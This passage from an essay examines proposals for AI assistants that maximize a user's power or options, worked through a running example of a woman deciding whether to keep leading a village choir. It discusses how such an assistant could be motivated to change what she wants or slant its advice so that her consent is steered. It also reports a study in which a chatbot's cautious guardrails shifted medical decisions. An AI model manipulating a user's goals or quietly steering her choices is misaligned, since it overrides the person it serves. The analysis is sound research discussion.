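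According to Kis, the ascetic must either keep his beliefs and save nothing for the hedonist he might become, or save and in effect abandon them. That seems too strict, since people hold beliefs with more or less confidence, and an ascetic who keeps a small pension is hardly a fraud. But Kis is right that how much to save is itself an ethical decision. It depends on how sure the ascetic is of his beliefs and how much he would despise that hedonist, and a measure that ignores his aims includes neither.

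Sometimes a person wants to limit what their later self can do for this reason. Kis recalls Derek Parfit's example of an idealistic young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to have become a conservative by then and to want to keep it. So he signs a document that gives the land away, and arranges that it can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He is using the power he has now to stop a later change in his ends from undoing the gift. An assistant devoted to keeping his options open would advise him not to sign.

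## Ways to make the person's own ends count

A power-maximizing assistant's score leaves out how much the young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land. The obvious fix is to add it. Other proposals still leave his aims out, and instead change how far ahead the assistant looks, how hard it maximizes or how it responds to orders.

### Weighting goals by evidence

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course between their own approach and goal inference. The assistant would start without knowing the person's goal and update its beliefs as it learned. It would weight each possible goal in its score by how likely that goal is to be the person's own. If it learned quickly, it would behave almost like a goal-inferring assistant, and if it learned nothing, it would remain a pure empowerment maximizer.

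This is a smaller change than it sounds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the equal sum over goals already has a Bayesian reading, in which every goal on the list is equally likely to be the person's own. With ten goals, the choir's survival therefore has a weight of 0.1. Now give it a weight of w and share the rest equally among the nine other goals. Using Ana's invented attainments and squaring them as before, the weighted scores are:

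- choir: 0.81w + 0.04(1 − w)
- degree: 0.16w + 0.24(1 − w)
- city job: 0.09w + 0.25(1 − w)

| Weight on the choir's survival | Choir | Degree | City job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (equal weights) | 0.117 | 0.232 | **0.234** |
| 0.2 | 0.194 | **0.224** | 0.218 |
| 0.3 | **0.271** | 0.216 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | **0.425** | 0.200 | 0.170 |

Leading the choir comes first once w passes about 0.24. With plain attainments instead of squares, it comes first once w passes one third, which is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation about Ana changing her mind. (Between the two thresholds, the squared score recommends the choir even though the job gives her a slightly better chance overall, because squaring favours a single reliable success.)

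The assistant doesn't need much evidence to raise w from 0.1 to 0.24. It needs to observe something about 2.8 times as likely if Ana's goal is the choir as if it is something else. Suppose she would attend 90% of rehearsals if the choir is her goal, and 50%, out of habit, if it isn't. Seeing her at rehearsal on two Thursdays would raise w to 0.26, and a third would raise it to 0.39, if each week counts as independent evidence. Ana could also just tell the assistant her goal.

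The method depends on inferring goals, though, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Inference works worst when people pursue general-purpose goods. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal, and one obstacle is that different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Ana might save money for the choir's hall, for her pension or for a house, so the assistant can learn little from her savings about which she wants. If the assistant had already talked her into the city job, and she would have taken it whatever her goal was, it would learn nothing about her goal from her taking it. An assistant that starts with equal weights and gives advice early can therefore lose the evidence it needs to correct those weights.

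Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if designers reward the assistant for getting people to reveal their goals, the reward is the same whether the controls work or every button produces the wrong outcome. For example, someone who presses the choir button and gets a management course has still revealed her goal perfectly, so the assistant earns the full reward.

Changing weights also give the assistant a reason to change what Ana wants, which fixed equal weights did not. Suppose it judges next year's options by what she will want next year. If all the weight is on the choir and her best chance of saving it is 0.6, her score is 0.36. If the assistant persuades her to want instead something the degree gives her a 0.7 chance of getting, her score rises to 0.49. The assistant could score the future by today's weights, but then it would have a reason to stop her from changing her mind. The nobleman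 wanted that kind of help, but most people wouldn't want it by default.

Heitzig and Potham also mention adjusting how fast the assistant unlearns. Some unlearning is sensible because people change, but it can undo the repair. Suppose w has reached 0.6 and then moves a tenth of the remaining distance back toward 0.1 every month the assistant learns nothing new. After 13 months the assistant goes back to recommending the degree, and after 29 months it goes back to recommending the job, only because Ana hasn't mentioned the choir.

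### Matching the person's patience

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's. The assistant would then sacrifice some of the person's long-term wealth to give them options sooner. Cannell warns against discounting the future too steeply, because the argument that power serves nearly all goals depends on giving weight to the long term.

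Matching would help someone whose main complaint is that the assistant saves too much, but it would do little for Ana. Two people with the same discount factor and the same options would get the same advice, even if one loved singing in the choir and the other hated singing. Matching also wouldn't put the choir back among the options the assistant shows her. In the earlier example, an assistant that could predict her mistakes left the choir out whenever its discount factor was above about 0.53 per period. If a period is a year, Ana would have to value next year only about half as much as this one before matching made any difference.

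Zhao objects that a fixed time limit creates edge cases. With a limit of ten years, the assistant ignores a pension that starts at 65 when a woman is 54, then counts it in full when she turns 55. The limit also moves forward each year, so saved money always looks useful within the next ten years and the assistant never favours spending it. Zhao thinks the limit may have to adjust to circumstances, which isn't trivial to build.

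Cannell's answer is that death already sets a limit, since a person's power eventually falls to zero. This stops an assistant from saving for years Ana won't live to see. But it doesn't give the assistant a reason to let her spend the money before she dies, because unspent money keeps her options open for as long as she lives.

### Learned values for now, power for later

Cannell's preferred solution is for the assistant to learn what people want in the short term and pursue their power in the long term. Cannell considers short-term wants much easier to model, and they account for the clearest cases in which people knowingly give up power, such as an expensive meal eaten alone. This is why the essay's title includes the word "almost".

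The division works well for meals, but it sorts ends by date, and the worry is about ends that few other people share. The assistant learns that Ana will enjoy next Thursday's rehearsal, but her wish that the choir still exist in thirty years falls on the power side, where the assistant again treats it as one possible goal among many.

Designers would also have to decide how to weigh pleasure against power. Suppose the assistant judges the next two years by the values it has learned and the twenty years after that by power, without discounting. Leading the choir gives Ana two years of singing but leaves her with one bit less power in each of the later years than the city job would. The assistant would favor the choir only if she values a year of singing more than ten times as much as it values one bit of power for a year. A designer who doesn't know the person's goal has no good way to choose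 this weight, as with the weight on empowerment in the lunar-lander copilot.

Zhao considers adding a higher-level program that would detect when a person intends to commit to something, then switch the assistant from pursuing power to helping with that goal. Zhao expects this to have many of the usual problems of aligning AI with people's intentions. Still, commitments are often easier to detect than goals, because people sign leases, make promises and announce decisions. A program that recognized only these would help Ana once she had agreed to lead the choir for another year, but not while she was still deciding, when advice matters most.

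Cannell also argues that because people's values drift, predictions about what someone will want become less certain the further ahead they are made, until every goal is about equally likely. Cannell treats this as a reason to maximize power, but it is an equally good reason for a smoother version, which begins with Ana's actual goal and gradually lowers its weight. Suppose the weight is 0.9 today and the part above 0.1 shrinks by 5% for each year ahead. On plain attainments, the choir then remains the better choice for each of the next 24 years, whereas under the two-year division her goal would lose its special place after two years.

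### A minimum of power

An assistant could also keep power above a floor instead of maximizing it. Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the assistant infers the user's own goals by an ordinary method and helps with them, but only through actions that don't reduce human power in the long run. An action is allowed if its expected long-term score is at least as good as the score for staying at today's level of power forever.

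With a floor, the assistant has no reason to prefer a larger salary for its own sake once Ana is safely above it.

However, today's level is a bad place to set it. Ana has about 2 bits of power before she chooses among her three options, and between 0.23 and 1.23 afterwards, depending on her choice. All three options would fail the test, so the assistant could only help her put off the decision. If it expected her to choose soon regardless of what it did, it might have no permissible action. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy.

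A fixed floor works better if it is low. At 0.2 bits, all three options pass and the assistant can help with the choir. At 1 bit, only the degree and the job pass, so instead of merely pushing Ana toward those two, the assistant can't help with the choir at all. A sensible floor would protect her from eviction or untreated illness and leave everything above that to her. Even that floor would hinder an ascetic who gives away everything beyond bare subsistence, and anyone else whose goal is to have very little.

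Heitzig and Potham's test also applies to the combined power of everyone affected, which can give odd results. With their inequality setting at 1, Ana's loss of power from choosing the choir would be offset if ten neighbours with 2 bits each gained about 0.4 bits apiece from having a choir in the village. The assistant could then help her, but only because the choir increases her neighbours' power. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first adds up each person's power over a lifetime, which would suit individual floors better.

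### Maximizing softly

Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, and a strength parameter sets how much more likely. They don't want it to maximize power fully because their measure will miss some aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those to very undesirable levels.

Suppose the assistant will permanently push Ana toward one of her three options. With the strength and the other adjustable settings at 1, the chance of each option is proportional to its original sum of squares (1.17, 2.32 and 2.34). The assistant pushes her toward the choir 20% of the time and toward each of the other two about 40% of the time. At a strength of 5, which Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 locked-door experiment, the choir's share falls below 2%.

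Choosing at random is a reasonable precaution against errors in the measure, but it doesn't take Ana's goal into account. A neighbour with the same options who hates singing would also have a 20% chance of being pushed toward the choir. Random choice varies the advice across a population, so fewer people would end up in identical jobs, but the advice wouldn't fit any of them better. Ana is also unlikely to get sustained support for the choir. If the assistant chooses afresh each time she asks, the chance that it favours the choir three times in a row is under 1%.

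### Why a short menu doesn't stop accumulation

Heitzig and Potham's model already limits how many options the assistant offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. Suppose a person is r times as likely to pick the option they want as any given other one. From a menu of k options, they pick the right one with probability r/(r + k − 1). Squaring this and adding it up over the k options gives

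k × r² / (r + k − 1)²

This is largest when k = r − 1, which gives the nine options of the earlier example for a person with r = 10. A higher exponent gives reliability more weight and shortens the menu. With an exponent of 3, the best number of options is four or five.

The limit applies to how many options the person chooses among at once, not to how much they own. Nine options give this person about 1.5 bits. If money pays for a second, independent choice from another nine, that adds another 1.5 bits, and so does a third. A good assistant can spare a rich person long lists by presenting what their fortune makes possible a few options at a time. Power could stop rising with money if the money brought all its options at once, but the assistant has a strong incentive to prevent that. A short menu can even make things worse for Ana, because the choir is the first option the assistant would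 drop to shorten it.

### Asking twice and then obeying

If Ana tells Heitzig and Potham's assistant that she will lead the choir, and confirms it when asked, the assistant helps her. This protects someone who already knows what she wants, especially if the assistant has made a binding promise to carry out her choice.

The confirmation step protects her much less against advice that came before the order, because it catches only slips. Suppose slanted advice has convinced her that the choir is doomed, so she intends to take the job in the city. She means what she says both times, so confirmation makes it more certain that she will end up there.

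A medical experiment gives some idea of how advice can shape decisions that other people formally control. For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot. Physicians still decided what to prescribe, but access reduced prescribing in categories where overuse is well documented and increased diagnostic testing. The researchers attribute the direction of the change to defensive guardrails from the chatbot's training, and note that developers' objectives may differ from the health system's. The effects came through the patients' own use of the chatbot and didn't spread to the same physicians' other patients.

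The change may well have been an improvement if overtreatment was the problem, but the patients with access were less satisfied and said they were less inclined to follow medical advice. The chatbot's cautious slant changed real decisions without it disobeying anyone, and a slant toward money or credentials could presumably do the same.

One commenter under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that the AI always ask permission, by offering to help when someone seems to be trying to empower themselves. This would stop it from acting without Ana's knowledge. But consent has the same weakness as obedience if the AI has already influenced what she will consent to.

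A better check would compare Ana's order with what she said she wanted before the assistant gave any advice. The lasting record of users' goals that Molinaro and colleagues propose would make this possible. If Ana said earlier that the choir comes first and now orders the assistant to accept the city job, the assistant could ask what changed. Ellis and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having their coding assistant leave the important design decisions to the programmer, but an adviser can't do that when the person is asking for advice on the decision itself.

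### Advice that fits a person's values

The most detailed recent attempt to fit advice to individuals uses their general values rather than their goals. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as achievement, security and caring for others. From 959 American respondents, they selected 152 with very different profiles. They also created 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. Such conflicts seem common, as the study found them in a quarter of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

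Their method first rates how relevant each value is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies that rating by the person's score for the value, which is how much more or less they care about it than about their values on average, and selects the two values with the highest results. Suppose Ana scores +1.2 for caring for others, +0.3 for security and −0.8 for achievement, and the relevance ratings for her question about the city job are 1, 0.5 and 1. The results are 1.2, 0.15 and −0.8. The method would then prompt the model to align its recommendation with caring for others and security, and to give achievement less priority.

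Poole and Jahanbakhsh then had another model rate how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and compared the resulting order with the person's own. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Quality of reasoning is scored from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Correlation with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.13 | 4.00 |
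| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The two selected values and those to play down | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost no help, which is a reason against having assistants guess people's aims from the groups they belong to. Supplying only the relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. These results are for a small open model, but the prompting methods ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

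Human readers noticed a much smaller difference than the automatic judge did. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the selected values 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers written with the targeted prompt. They also saw a smaller loss of quality, from 4.10 to 3.88 for the version with extra training.

The method worked least well for people who put power, status, achievement and material resources first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models lean by default toward caution and concern for others, which makes the opposite priorities harder to express. This is compatible with the Reddit study, in which chatbots chose connection least often, because that study recorded which option a model picked, while this one measured which values its answers expressed. For example, a model could write warmly about Ana's singers and still tell her to take the job.

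A value profile is also too coarse to identify a particular end. Ana might have the same 19 scores as a hospice volunteer who doesn't sing. For the city job, the assistant could use the profile to see that achievement matters little to her, but she would still have to mention the choir.

A profile also doesn't change what the assistant is trying to do. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that answers in line with a person's values are likely to be more persuasive, and that someone who wanted to influence people could exploit this. An assistant that still maximized Ana's power could use her profile to present the city job as the caring choice, arguing that a higher salary would let her do more for her father.
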